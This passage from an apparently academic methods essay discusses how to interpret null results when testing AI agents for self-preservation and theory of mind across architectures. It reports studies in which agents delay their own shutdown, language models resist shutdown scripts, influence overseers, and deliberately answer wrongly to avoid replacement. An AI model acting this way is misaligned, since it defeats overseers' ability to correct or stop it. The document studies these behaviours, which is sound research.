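The network was a multilayer perceptron with three layers of 512 units and no memory or attention. Cullen and colleagues trained it from scratch with PPO or A2C on 976 boards and tested it on 200 boards with new designs. They used a discount factor of 0.99 and did five runs for each algorithm. Their "default agents" earned only the value of each coin they collected.

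The main measure was neutrality, the entropy of the agent's choice between a short and a long episode:

−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l),

where Pr(l) is the probability that the episode lasts l steps. An agent that presses the button half the time scores 1, and one that always or never presses scores 0. The default agents scored 0.000 on the test boards with both algorithms.

Agents that never pressed the button would have scored the same, so this result doesn't prove that the default agents always delayed shutdown. Cullen and colleagues give more direct evidence by showing how a typical default agent trained with PPO behaves on one test board. It goes to the button with a probability very near 1 and then usually collects a coin worth 4, although it could have reached a coin worth 2 without pressing. The paper doesn't report how often agents pressed the button across all the boards, so the experiment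 supports the claim that a small non-transformer agent can delay its own shutdown as a means to reward, but doesn't show how often this happens.

The default agents also did much worse on new boards. On the training boards, those trained with PPO collected 94.7 percent of the coin value available in the time they had, but on the test boards they collected only 66.7 percent. If such an agent missed the button on an unfamiliar board, a group could not conclude from this that it was indifferent to shutdown.

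Cullen and colleagues then switched to a reward called DReST, which gives less for coins when the agent repeatedly chooses the same episode length on the same board. Over a series of 32 attempts, the best strategy is to choose each length equally often and collect as much as possible in the time available. Agents trained this way scored 0.75 for neutrality with PPO and 0.77 with A2C. With the same network and nearly the same training settings, changing the reward was enough to replace a fixed choice of episode length with a mixed one. We can therefore learn little about an agent's architecture from how it responds to shutdown unless we know what it was rewarded for.

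The same contrast appeared in a transformer. Cullen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written multiple-choice versions of the task in which pressing the button always led to the more valuable coin. The model trained with the default reward chose the button in all 1,000 test questions, and the model trained with DReST chose it in 436.

They also gave the models 100 questions in which influencing a human overseer would delay shutdown. The default models chose to influence the overseer 91 percent of the time, and the DReST models did so 47 percent of the time. In the printed example, influencing the overseer raises the expected number of coins only from 23.5 to 24.5.

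### Capable transformers that comply

Large language models also give null results when they lose nothing by being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of trials by finding a way to continue. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think shutdown would do anything but interrupt it.

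*Revisiting the shutdown problem* also cites a 2025 investigation by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. In the team's version of the task, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in only 7 percent of 1,000 trials. When the prompt warned the model that it might have to shut down and told it to comply, the figure rose to 84 percent. It reached 100 percent when the prompt explained how to comply and made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths. Compliance stayed at 100 percent when the team told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time with the clarified prompts.

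The team's control experiment is the closest parallel to a gridworld that gives the agent no reason to press the button. The team used the original wording but asked for the shutdown only after the models had submitted their answers. All three models complied in every trial. These null results from capable transformers are what we would expect if the models valued survival only as a means, because shutdown could no longer affect their answers. They count against a strong desire to survive for its own sake.

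Schlatter and colleagues partly replied to this in their 2026 paper, where they also tried clearer instructions. A request to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Adding that the model should allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task left Grok 4 at 67 percent. Its resistance fell to 2 percent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Ambiguity therefore explains much of the resistance but perhaps not all of Grok 4's. The DeepMind team had not tested Grok 4, and it found the other group's earlier clarified prompts less effective than its own, so the wording may explain part of the difference.

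A model that obeys a clear instruction could still have a tendency to preserve itself. It may recognise that staying on would help with the maths but give the instruction more weight. A small agent trained from scratch has no instructions to obey, so its null result is easier to interpret in this respect.

Null results of this kind are probably more common than the published literature suggests. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that there is evidence for it but the evidence has serious limitations. They warn that they chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking positive findings because null results attract less attention.

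### How much depends on the scenario

SurvAIval, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, covers many more situations, with 142 scenarios that each give a language model a decision about its own future. Rates of self-preservation ranged from 4 to 64 percent across models, and sometimes differed widely between models from the same developer. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed self-preservation in 61 percent of episodes, while Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates.

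The type of decision mattered about as much as the model. Self-preservation was most common, at 69 percent, when the model had to give up access or computing power. Accepting shutdown, which earlier researchers had studied most, ranked near the middle of the nine types. So an off-switch may not be the most sensitive test for a small agent either. The gridworld group could add a cell that slows its agent or narrows its view.

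Zhang and colleagues also varied what the model stood to lose. In 12 scenarios with every pressure towards self-preservation set high, models showed self-preservation and blocked the outcome the human needed in 24 percent of episodes. The rate fell to 12 percent when models faced a restricted mode instead of permanent deletion. Claude Haiku 5.5's rate dropped by 39 percentage points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's barely changed. A low-stakes test could find self-preservation in one model and not in another, even if both would resist deletion.

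Other comparisons kept the decision the same and changed who or what it would harm. Models deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24 percent of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5 percent when the score had no consequences. But they sometimes protected other things. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10 percent of episodes, and in 54 percent when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. When a cost cut threatened either the model or an ordinary software tool, models protected the tool 64 percent of the time and themselves 51 percent of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

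The gridworld group could run a similar comparison with two off-switches, one that freezes its agent and one that freezes the partner, set up so that either shutdown loses the same number of parcels. An agent that disables both equally often is protecting the supply of parcels, as the convergence argument predicts. If it disables only its own, it may have learned something more specific about itself. If it disables neither, even though pressing the buttons would increase its discounted reward, a lack of incentive doesn't explain the result, and the group should next check whether the agent ever discovered what the buttons do.

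## How many training runs a null result needs

The gridworld group trained its agent five times and got five null results. Even if the test is sensitive and the environment rewards the property, these results may only mean that agents uncommonly learn it. Three in ten of Wu and Xiao's agents learned to repair garbled messages. At that success rate, five runs would all fail 17 percent of the time.

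Later researchers overturned a null result about in-context learning, and their reversal shows how easily this can happen. In-context learning is learning from examples in the input without any change to the network's weights. The gridworld group was looking for a similar ability, since an agent that works out its partner's speed during an episode also learns from recent input while its weights stay fixed.

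### A null result that did not last

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers, LSTMs and plain RNNs to label handwritten characters. Each training sequence showed eight characters with their labels and then a ninth without one. In 90 percent of the sequences, which they called bursty, the ninth character had already appeared three times, so a network could copy its label from the examples. But every character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could also memorise the labels. To tell these strategies apart, they tested the networks on new characters with randomly assigned labels, where memorised labels don't help and guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

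Chan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs and plain RNNs, matched for depth, width and number of parameters. They trained 30 LSTMs and 30 plain RNNs for 500,000 steps each. Each run had its own randomly drawn learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the weights), and no setting was run twice. Some of the transformers learned from the examples, but no RNN or LSTM ever did better than chance. The researchers concluded that architecture mattered as well as data.

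In *Is Attention Required for ICL?*, Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) did 1,512 training runs on the same kind of task with a much wider range of architectures. All three recurrent networks they tried (plain RNN, LSTM and GRU) showed in-context learning in some runs, but not on average across runs. RetNet, a newer design related to state-space models, showed it in 2 of 108 runs. LightConv, a convolutional network, never showed it, perhaps because it weights past inputs in a fixed way.

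The best GRU run reached about 87 percent accuracy, the best LSTM about 74 percent and the best plain RNN about 68 percent. These results refute the claim that recurrent networks never score above chance on this task, but the best transformers did much better, at 96 percent.

The success rate also depends on the task. When Lee and colleagues used simpler problems that a network could solve only by learning from the examples, all the architectures succeeded, including LightConv, and RetNet was among the best. RetNet's low rate on the character task therefore reflects a strong tendency to memorise when memorising also works. Similarly, the gridworld agent could be capable of learning to model its partner but rarely do so if it can collect most of the parcels without it.

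### What later work adds

Research on state-space models has since made a general null result about non-transformers untenable. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) reports that even a single-layer Mamba, a popular state-space model, efficiently learns the statistics of a random sequence from context, unlike transformers. In *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026), a small Mamba beat a comparable transformer at predicting text whose hidden topic kept changing. But in *Retrievit* (2026), pure state-space models were worse than a transformer at retrieving items from their input, even when they had a larger state. Some hybrids of the two did better than the transformer and learned faster.

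Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, give a theoretical reason for this pattern. They show that a simple state-space model is better than simple attention at keeping a running estimate from noisy evidence. But the state-space models they analysed need exponentially more width than attention to find a past item by its content. Tracking a partner's speed looks more like keeping a running estimate, so a null result on that task would be harder to blame on the lack of attention.

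Some apparent weaknesses also depend on the test. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) gave pretrained models of about a billion parameters worked examples of tasks such as classifying hate speech. Correct examples barely helped Mamba2 or the hybrid Zamba2. They then swapped the labels consistently, so that "hate" might always mean "non-hate", and asked the models to follow the new rule. Every model, including those two, improved with examples, which more runs of the original test would not have revealed.

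### What zero successes rule out

If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then n runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95 percent upper bound on the success rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The bound is roughly 3/n once n is more than about 30. The table shows it for several numbers of runs. It also shows how often a network with RetNet's success rate of 2 in 108 would fail in every run, and how strongly that outcome favours "this network never succeeds" over "it succeeds in 2 of 108 runs".

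| Runs, all failures | Upper bound on success rate | Chance of this at 2 in 108 | Weight in favour of "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 91% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 26% | 83% | 1.2 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 57% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 3% | 15% | 6.5 |
| 161 | 1.8% | 5% | 20 |

The gridworld group's five failed runs are thus compatible with a GRU that learns to model its partner in almost half of its runs. They are some evidence against the claim that the GRU nearly always succeeds, but almost none against the claim that it occasionally does. A group should therefore decide what success rate it wants to rule out before it chooses the number of runs. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success, it needs 9 runs if the success rate is 3 in 10, but about 161 if it is 2 in 108.

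Even the figure of 161 is very uncertain, because it is based on only two successes. The 95 percent confidence interval for RetNet's rate runs from 0.2 to 6.5 percent, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from about 45 to 1,330. The counts alone also don't show that LightConv differs from RetNet, because a network with RetNet's rate would fail 108 times in a row about 13 percent of the time.

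The bounds also apply only to successes that the test detects. If the test's sensitivity is 0.55, the group has to divide the bound by 0.55, and ten failures are then consistent with a true rate as high as 47 percent.

### Why a sweep complicates the count

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, with no shared fault such as a bug in the environment, and that each has the same chance of success. A sweep over many combinations of settings breaks the second assumption, because a learning rate that works for one network may be useless for another.

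The bound still holds for the average success rate across the sweep. If the rates differ, the probability that every run fails is the product of (1 − p_i) over all runs, which is never more than (1 − p̄)^n, where p̄ is the average rate. But one setting could work well even if the average is low. Suppose the group tries ten settings three times each and all 30 runs fail. The upper bound on the average rate is 9.5 percent, but for any single setting, with only three runs, it is 63 percent.

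This may explain how Chan and colleagues missed the LSTM's ability in 30 runs. They drew learning rates evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.00001 to 0.1, which spans four factors of ten. Lee and colleagues used only 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001, which span one, so about a quarter of the earlier runs should have fallen within that range. If no other learning rates work, only about eight of the 30 LSTM runs count, and the upper bound for a suitable setting rises from 9.5 to 31 percent. Matching the number of parameters did not prevent this problem, because networks of equal size can need different training settings. The two groups' training schedules also differed in other ways, so the learning rate is a plausible but unproven explanation.

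RetNet's rate has a similar problem. Its 108 runs probably consist of 27 at each of four proportions of bursty sequences, from none to all. No architecture learned from context when none of the sequences were bursty, because the examples were then almost never useful. Leaving those runs out gives 2 successes in 81, and the number of runs needed falls from 161 to 120. If both successes came from the same setting, which had only three seeds, RetNet's rate there might be as high as two in three, in which case three runs at that setting would have been enough.

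The gridworld group would do better to split its runs into two stages. It could first try many settings with one or two seeds each and keep the few whose agents deliver the most parcels. It could then use most of its runs to test new seeds at those settings, where repeated failures would be easy to interpret.

### The best run and the average run

A single good run shows that a network can acquire an ability, but the success rate across runs shows whether it usually does. Lee and colleagues reported both best and average accuracy, and the two give opposite impressions of recurrent networks. An average can also obscure rare successes. If 2 of 27 runs reach 88 percent accuracy and the rest guess at 50 percent, the average is 53 percent.

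Transformers can also succeed or fail at a task depending on the random seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly, with few in between. The split remained when they replaced the pass-or-fail score with a continuous measure of error.

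As the transformers grew, the proportion of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success. Somebody who trained one network of each size would probably have concluded that the smaller ones couldn't learn the task, although some of them could. Transformers with only one layer failed however wide they were, so there was also a minimum depth. It took many seeds to distinguish the networks that sometimes learned the task from those that never did.

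The best run and the success rate also test different claims. If only 2 percent of capable GRUs in a suitable environment learned to model their partners, the best run would establish the existential claim, but the low success rate would be strong evidence against the architecture-general claim.

A comparison with transformers needs several runs of each architecture. Suppose ten GRUs all fail and three of ten transformers succeed. If both had the same success rate, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 21 percent of the time (by Fisher's exact test), so this result is only weak evidence of a difference between the architectures.

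### Stopping too early, or looking too late

An ability can appear long after a network has mastered its main task. RetNet learned from context twice, both times after more than 30,000 training steps, while the architectures that learned most easily needed fewer than 10,000. If Lee and colleagues had stopped at 20,000 steps, which was enough for a transformer, they would have reported that RetNet never learns from context.

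When an ability appears also varies between seeds. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined Pythia language models of five sizes, with ten seeds per size. The ability to continue a repeated string appeared at widely different points in training. Some of the smaller models never acquired it, while all ten models did at each of the two largest sizes.

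The change was usually abrupt, and the probability of the right answer stayed very low until shortly before it. A flat curve therefore doesn't show that further training would be useless. Baherwani and colleagues recovered most of the ability by copying the attention patterns from just after the change into the model from just before it, so the earlier model mainly lacked those patterns.

Testing only at the end of training can also produce a null result. With 90 percent bursty sequences, the best GRU run of Lee and colleagues was at chance after 10,000 steps, 82 percent accurate after 30,000 and 57 percent accurate after 100,000. Chan and colleagues also saw some transformers drift from in-context learning towards memorisation. The gridworld group should save copies of its agent throughout training and test all of them.

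With a fixed compute budget, longer runs mean fewer runs. A hundred runs of 10,000 steps take about as much compute as ten runs of 100,000, but RetNet would have failed every one of the shorter runs, and the larger number of failures would have looked far more convincing. A reasonable compromise is to run a few agents for much longer than seems necessary, see when any late changes occur, and set the length of the remaining runs accordingly.

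### Showing that an effect is small

A finding of no significant difference is a weaker claim than a finding that the difference is small. In *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025), LSTMs, GRUs and a standard transformer did not differ significantly on an in-context prediction task, whereas a plain RNN did significantly worse with at least 17 examples. The first three networks may be about equally good, or the experiment may have been too small to separate them.

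In an equivalence test, the experimenter decides in advance on the largest effect that would be too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. In the usual version, the entire 90 percent confidence interval for the effect has to lie within that distance of zero.

Suppose the gridworld group measures how many more parcels its agent delivers than the best program that treats all partners alike. Perfect knowledge of the partner is worth 1 parcel, and the group decides that a gain below 0.2 is negligible. In five runs the average gain is 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs. The interval goes from −0.14 to 0.24, so the gain is not significantly different from zero, but the group can't rule out a gain of 0.2 or more. With the same average and standard deviation over 20 runs, the interval would go from −0.03 to 0.13, and the group could report that the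 average gain is negligible.

The equivalence test applies only to the average gain across runs. If one GRU in fifty models its partner well, the average gain will still be tiny, and the test will pass. Researchers should plot every run separately and report the number of successes alongside the test.

### When a large search finds too much

The more runs an experimenter makes, the more likely an imperfect test is to produce a false positive. Suppose the test has a false-positive rate of 0.02 and none of the agents has the property. In 161 independent runs, the experimenter should expect about three false positives, and the chance of at least one is 96 percent. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0003. Testing many saved copies of each agent adds more opportunities for error.

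Lee and colleagues had two safeguards against lucky runs. They chose each architecture's best run by its accuracy on one set of data and reported its accuracy on another, where a run that had been lucky on the first set would tend to score lower. Their runs without bursty sequences also served as a negative control. Even the best of those runs stayed between 46 and 54 percent accuracy throughout training, so the plain RNN's 68 percent is unlikely to be noise.

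The gridworld group could treat a success in a large search as a candidate and test the same agent again on new episodes. It should also repeat the winning setting with ten new seeds. If three or more of those agents pass, chance is a poor explanation, since a false-positive rate of 0.02 would produce that result less than once in a thousand attempts. The agents could still be passing because of a misleading habit, such as going wherever parcels pile up. New seeds would probably learn the same habit, so the group would need a board on which it fails.

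## Matching capability across architectures

Transformers fail tests of theory of mind too. Trott and colleagues tested 41 language models, all transformers, on belief stories, and only 14 responded reliably to whether a character had watched someone move an object. A model picked at random from the 41 would have had about a two-in-three chance of giving a null result. That result wouldn't show that transformers can't track beliefs, because others did, and larger models tended to do better.

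A null result from a weak GRU deserves the same caution. If transformers at the GRU's level of ability also fail, the gridworld group should expect a null whether or not architecture matters, so the result has a likelihood ratio of about 1. If those transformers succeed, the null is much more informative. Suppose 16 of 20 equally able transformers learn to model their partner. Under the architecture-general claim, a GRU should then have about a 0.8 probability of doing so, like the capable agent considered earlier. With a good test, its null would have a likelihood ratio of about 3.6 against the claim.

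The difficulty is deciding which transformer counts as equally able.

### Size, compute and experience

Parameter count is the easiest thing to match, but networks with equal counts can still differ in working memory and arithmetic per step. A GRU layer with 128 inputs and a hidden state of 128 numbers has 3 × (128² + 128²), or about 98,000 weights. An ordinary transformer layer of width d has about 12d², so a layer of width 90 has nearly the same number. But with a window of 64 steps, the transformer layer keeps a key and a value for every step, or 2 × 90 × 64 = 11,520 numbers, while the GRU carries forward only 128. If the GRU then fails at a task that needs a good memory, researchers might blame recurrence for a problem that a wider hidden state would fix.

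Matching by training compute holds the total amount of arithmetic fixed. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained convolutional agents on two video games and calculated compute as

C = M × D,

where M is the number of operations the network spends on each frame and D is the number of frames it trains on. Agents with the same C can still differ in size and experience. A transformer that costs four times as much per frame as a GRU gets only a quarter of the frames.

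The best way to divide the compute budget also changes with its size. In both games, when compute increased tenfold, the best network became about 2.7 times larger and the best batch size also grew. A group that tests each architecture at one arbitrary size may therefore be comparing a well-sized transformer with a badly sized GRU. It should compare the best agent of each kind that it can train within the budget.

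The group could instead give every agent the same amount of experience. With text, researchers can even give networks identical experience. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained a transformer, a Mamba and an RWKV (a modern recurrent network) on the same text in the same order, with six seeds for each. From the 80th training step onwards, the word probabilities of any two models had a correlation of at least 0.93, even across architectures.

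Reinforcement-learning agents can't have identical experience, because each agent's actions affect what it sees. An agent that stays near its partner early in training gets more evidence about the partner's speed. Training every agent on the same recorded games would remove this difference, but the agents would no longer learn by acting. Equal experience also favours architectures that learn quickly, and some abilities appear late, as in-context learning did in RetNet.

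### Loss and reward

Training loss measures what a language model has learned, regardless of the model's size or training time. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers and Mamba models using more than 6,000 saved copies from different points in training. Models trained on the same text to a similar training loss also had similar average losses on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, whatever their architecture. Changing the training text affected those test losses much more than changing the architecture did.

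Models with similar loss on the same text are therefore reasonably matched in average ability, but individual abilities can still differ, as retrieval did in *Retrievit*. Loss can also improve without a model getting more answers right. One Mamba model's loss on a set of hard science questions followed the usual curve, but the model never beat chance on them.

PPO has no comparable loss, because it calculates its loss from the agent's own changing behaviour and a lower value doesn't mean a better agent. The group has to use reward instead. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, explain why raw reward is an uneven measure. In the game StarPilot, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10 points, but little more to score 15 or 20. They propose measuring intrinsic performance, the least compute any network in a family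 would need to reach the same score. The gridworld group could use transformers as the family and report the least compute a transformer would need to match a GRU's score.

Zheng and colleagues rate agents using Elo, a system from chess. Each agent plays the same set of game levels alone, and for every pair of agents, the one with the higher score on a level wins it. Elo rose steadily with the logarithm of compute and predicted the performance of agents trained with up to 100 times more compute, whereas average reward did not extrapolate well. They could rate GRUs and transformers together using this method.

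Neither measure helps if the reward depends on the property being tested. In the simple parcel game, knowing the partner raises the best possible average from 3 parcels to 4. If a GRU and a transformer both average 3.5, both must be adapting to their partners, so matching them at that score rules out a null result for either. If both average 2.9, the GRU might be ignoring its partner but carrying parcels almost perfectly, while the transformer might be modeling its partner but falling more than a quarter short of the 4 parcels it could average. The group would then find a difference in theory of mind between two agents that also differ greatly in basic competence.

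### Control tasks

Matching agents by their scores on the four easier tasks on the group's ladder, which range from fetching parcels alone to using a partner's displayed speed, avoids this problem. It holds fixed the abilities that partner modelling depends on and lets size, compute and experience vary. This is usually the best match for testing the architecture-general claim, which is about any sufficiently capable agent, regardless of how it became capable.

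The control score must leave out the final task, in which the agent has to infer the speed. Other tasks can share a mechanism with the property in less obvious ways. Sahin and colleagues found that language models use shared mechanisms for false-belief tasks and false-photograph tasks, which ask what a photograph shows after the scene has changed, even though the photograph tasks involve no mind. If an architecture made those mechanisms hard to learn, its models would do badly on both tasks. Matching models on their false-photograph scores would then pair them with weak transformers that also failed both, which would hide the architecture's effect.

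Matching agents on memory can also remove the effect the group is looking for. If a GRU fails to model its partner because recurrence gives it a poor memory, a comparison matched on memory shows only whether architecture matters apart from memory. The group should report the comparison both with and without the memory task in the control score.

Control scores are also noisy. If the group picks a few GRUs because they scored unusually well, some were probably lucky and are weaker than the transformers it pairs them with. Scoring the chosen agents again on new episodes would reveal this. The tasks should be hard enough that neither architecture gets everything right, since two agents with perfect scores may still differ in ability.

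### The matched transformer control

A matched transformer control is a transformer trained from scratch in the same environment as the non-transformer, to the same level of ability. Both should have the same observations, reward and learning algorithm, and researchers should put equal effort into tuning each. Transformers can be unstable in reinforcement learning, so a control that fails after one attempt may only have had the wrong learning rate.

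Suppose the group trains three sizes of each architecture, with 20 runs per size. The control score is the average success rate on the four easier tasks. The numbers are invented.

| Network | Parameters | Control score | Runs that adapt to the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 55 | 0 of 20 |
| Medium transformer | 400,000 | 70 | 6 of 20 |
| Large transformer | 1,600,000 | 85 | 15 of 20 |
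| Small GRU | 100,000 | 40 | 0 of 20 |
| Medium GRU | 400,000 | 55 | 0 of 20 |
| Large GRU | 1,600,000 | 70 | 7 of 20 |

The medium GRU never adapts, and the likely explanation depends on which transformer it is compared with. The transformer with the same number of parameters adapts in 6 runs, a difference that would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test), which suggests that the architecture is responsible. The small transformer, which has the same control score as the medium GRU, never adapts either, which suggests a lack of general ability instead. The large GRU supports this second explanation, because it does about as well as the medium transformer once it reaches the same control score.

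Both comparisons are correct. In this example a GRU needs about four times as many parameters to reach a given level of ability, which matters to anyone choosing a network. This difference is not evidence against the architecture-general claim, because GRUs that reach the necessary level do acquire the property. If the large GRU had adapted in none of its 20 runs, it would have failed at a level of ability where transformers succeed 30 percent of the time, and both ways of matching would suggest that the architecture was responsible.

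### Finding the level at which to expect the property

The transformer rows also provide a reference curve. Plotting the share of successful runs against control score shows where the property begins to appear and how many GRU runs the group needs at each score. If GRUs succeed as often as transformers, the group needs nine runs at a score of 70, or three at 85, for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. At 55, even many GRU failures would be weak evidence about the architecture.

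Language models provide an example of such a curve. Trott and colleagues found that accuracy on the belief stories averaged 56.4 percent across the 41 models, where guessing gives 50, and rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Parameter count, the amount of training text and whether a model had been through instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) together explained 44 percent of the variation, and only parameter count was a significant predictor. The relationship was loose, and a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 did best, at 74.5 percent, although the sample included models more than twice its size. The researchers separately tested seven larger models, most with about 70 billion parameters. All seven responded to what the character had seen, but none was more accurate than the OLMo model.

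Comparing finished models can hide the effect of training. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested OLMo 2 and Pythia models saved at many points in training. The Pythia models, trained on about a tenth as much text as the OLMo models, stayed near chance at every size. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo models improved late in pretraining, but the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, did not. Size helped only with enough training, so a threshold in parameters alone would be misleading.

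They also tested whether the models could report facts about the scene, such as where an object was at the start and at the end. The 13-billion-parameter model generally learned to do this earlier than it learned to track beliefs, and did it better. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that grammar came even earlier in OLMo 2. The model passed 80 percent on a grammar test after seeing 0.05 percent of its training text, but needed 12.5 percent of the text to beat chance on false beliefs.

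### How solid the language-model threshold is

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the larger of their 17 models did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones. Their results for OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining show how much the apparent threshold depends on the question. The figures are percentages of correct answers for the two wordings of the final sentence.

| Story and wording | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
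|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "thinks" | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75 | 69 | 19 | 35 |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| Average | 52 | 57 | 64 | 73 |

The average rises smoothly, but no model beats 50 percent in all four conditions. Testing only false beliefs worded with "thinks" would give a threshold of about 7 billion parameters, while wording them with "goes to get" would give one of 13 billion or more. Rivière and colleagues, who calculated the probabilities slightly differently, found that even the 13-billion-parameter model was below chance with "goes to get."

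The table also shows a problem with true-belief stories, a popular control task. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) uses them as a baseline to separate poor comprehension from a lack of theory of mind. With the "thinks" wording, the 1-billion-parameter model scores 75 percent and the 32-billion-parameter model scores 35 percent, so matching models on that baseline would treat the smaller one as more capable.

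Two further experiments suggest that the larger models' success is fragile. Kouwenhoven and colleagues extracted the difference in activations between the two wordings and added it to a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model as it read the "goes to get" stories. Its answers shifted as if the story had said "thinks", improving on false beliefs and getting worse on true ones. Rivière and colleagues changed which character the question was about. In each story, one character moves an object, sometimes while another is away. The character who moves it always knows where it is, but when the question used "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model tended to predict that even this character would look in the old place. It also could not reliably report who had originally put the object there, which the other character's belief depends on.

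Steele and colleagues found a clearer threshold with a different task, in which a character sees one person paint a cup but misses someone else repainting it. Three models with 3 billion parameters failed and three with 7 billion succeeded. One of the smaller models was right 87 percent of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter the character saw came first or last. Steele and colleagues call the ability "architecture-general", but they compared only families of transformers.

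The gridworld group can't use any of these thresholds as a numerical target. A language model has to use its parameters to learn grammar, vocabulary and a great many facts before it can follow a story, whereas the Overcooked agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues learned to track their partners' speed with hidden states of only 128 numbers. Language models' scores also depend on verbal habits, such as how they respond to the word "thinks", that an agent trained from scratch never learns. And words of text can't be converted into steps in a gridworld. The order in which abilities appear is more likely to carry over. An agent that can't yet react to its partner's position is unlikely to have a useful estimate of the partner's speed, so success on the easier tasks will probably come first.

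### Scaling up one architecture instead

If training a good transformer control is too difficult, the group can train larger GRUs for longer and see whether partner modelling appears. This applies Bitterman's systematic variation to capability. If partner modelling appears once the control score is high enough, the earlier null result was due to a lack of general ability, and the group will have shown this without a cross-architecture match. If the control score keeps rising while partner modelling stays absent, a lack of general ability becomes a less convincing explanation.

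The trend can be hard to see from a few model sizes. On false-belief tests with "goes to get", OLMo 2's score fell from 25 to 4 percent between 1 and 7 billion parameters, then rose to 54 and 83 percent in the two larger models. A researcher with only the two smaller models would have concluded that larger models do worse. In the game Craftax, Zheng and colleagues found that the best network size rose with compute overall but fell over part of the range. They argue that predictable scaling laws need not exist for every reinforcement-learning environment.

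A flat trend also doesn't show when to stop scaling. Abilities can appear abruptly, so a defender of the architecture-general claim can always ask for a larger GRU. The reference curve from transformers gives the group a stopping point by showing the control score by which the property should have appeared. Scaling up is therefore most useful when the property eventually appears, and the group still needs transformers to interpret continued failure.

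### Mamba and RWKV as test cases

State-space and recurrent language models such as Mamba and RWKV are far more capable than a small GRU in a gridworld. They have also learned from human text, so researchers can't use them to study what emerges without it. But they are useful for comparing different architectures trained on the same text.

No published study appears to have tested theory of mind in a pure Mamba or RWKV language model. In 2017 and 2018, researchers tested memory networks, an older design, on false-belief stories, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues note that models could pass those tests using superficial heuristics.

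The nearest recent result is in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which included Jamba-1.5-Mini in a set of belief tests. Jamba averaged 61.8 percent, against 61.7 for the transformer Llama 3-8B and 60.8 for that model's instruction-tuned version. The instruction-tuned Llama is the closer comparison, because Jamba is also instruction-tuned. On the false-belief questions alone, that Llama scored 87.5 and 68.0 percent on the two types of story, and Jamba scored 74.0 and 60.5. The models also differ in size and training text, so this is not a matched comparison. More importantly, Jamba combines Mamba layers with attention layers (*Jamba*, 2024). Its success may depend on the attention layers, so it can't show that a model without attention would succeed.

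Direct tests of self-preservation seem to be missing too. In the closest work, *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) gave Mamba, RWKV and two transformers multiple-choice questions about several behaviours, including one labelled "Survival Instinct". They added a vector to each model's activations to push its answers towards or away from the behaviour. In a Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters, this changed the probability of the survival answer by at most 0.15. Researchers can influence a state-space model's answers about survival, but the experiment didn't test whether any model would resist being shut down.

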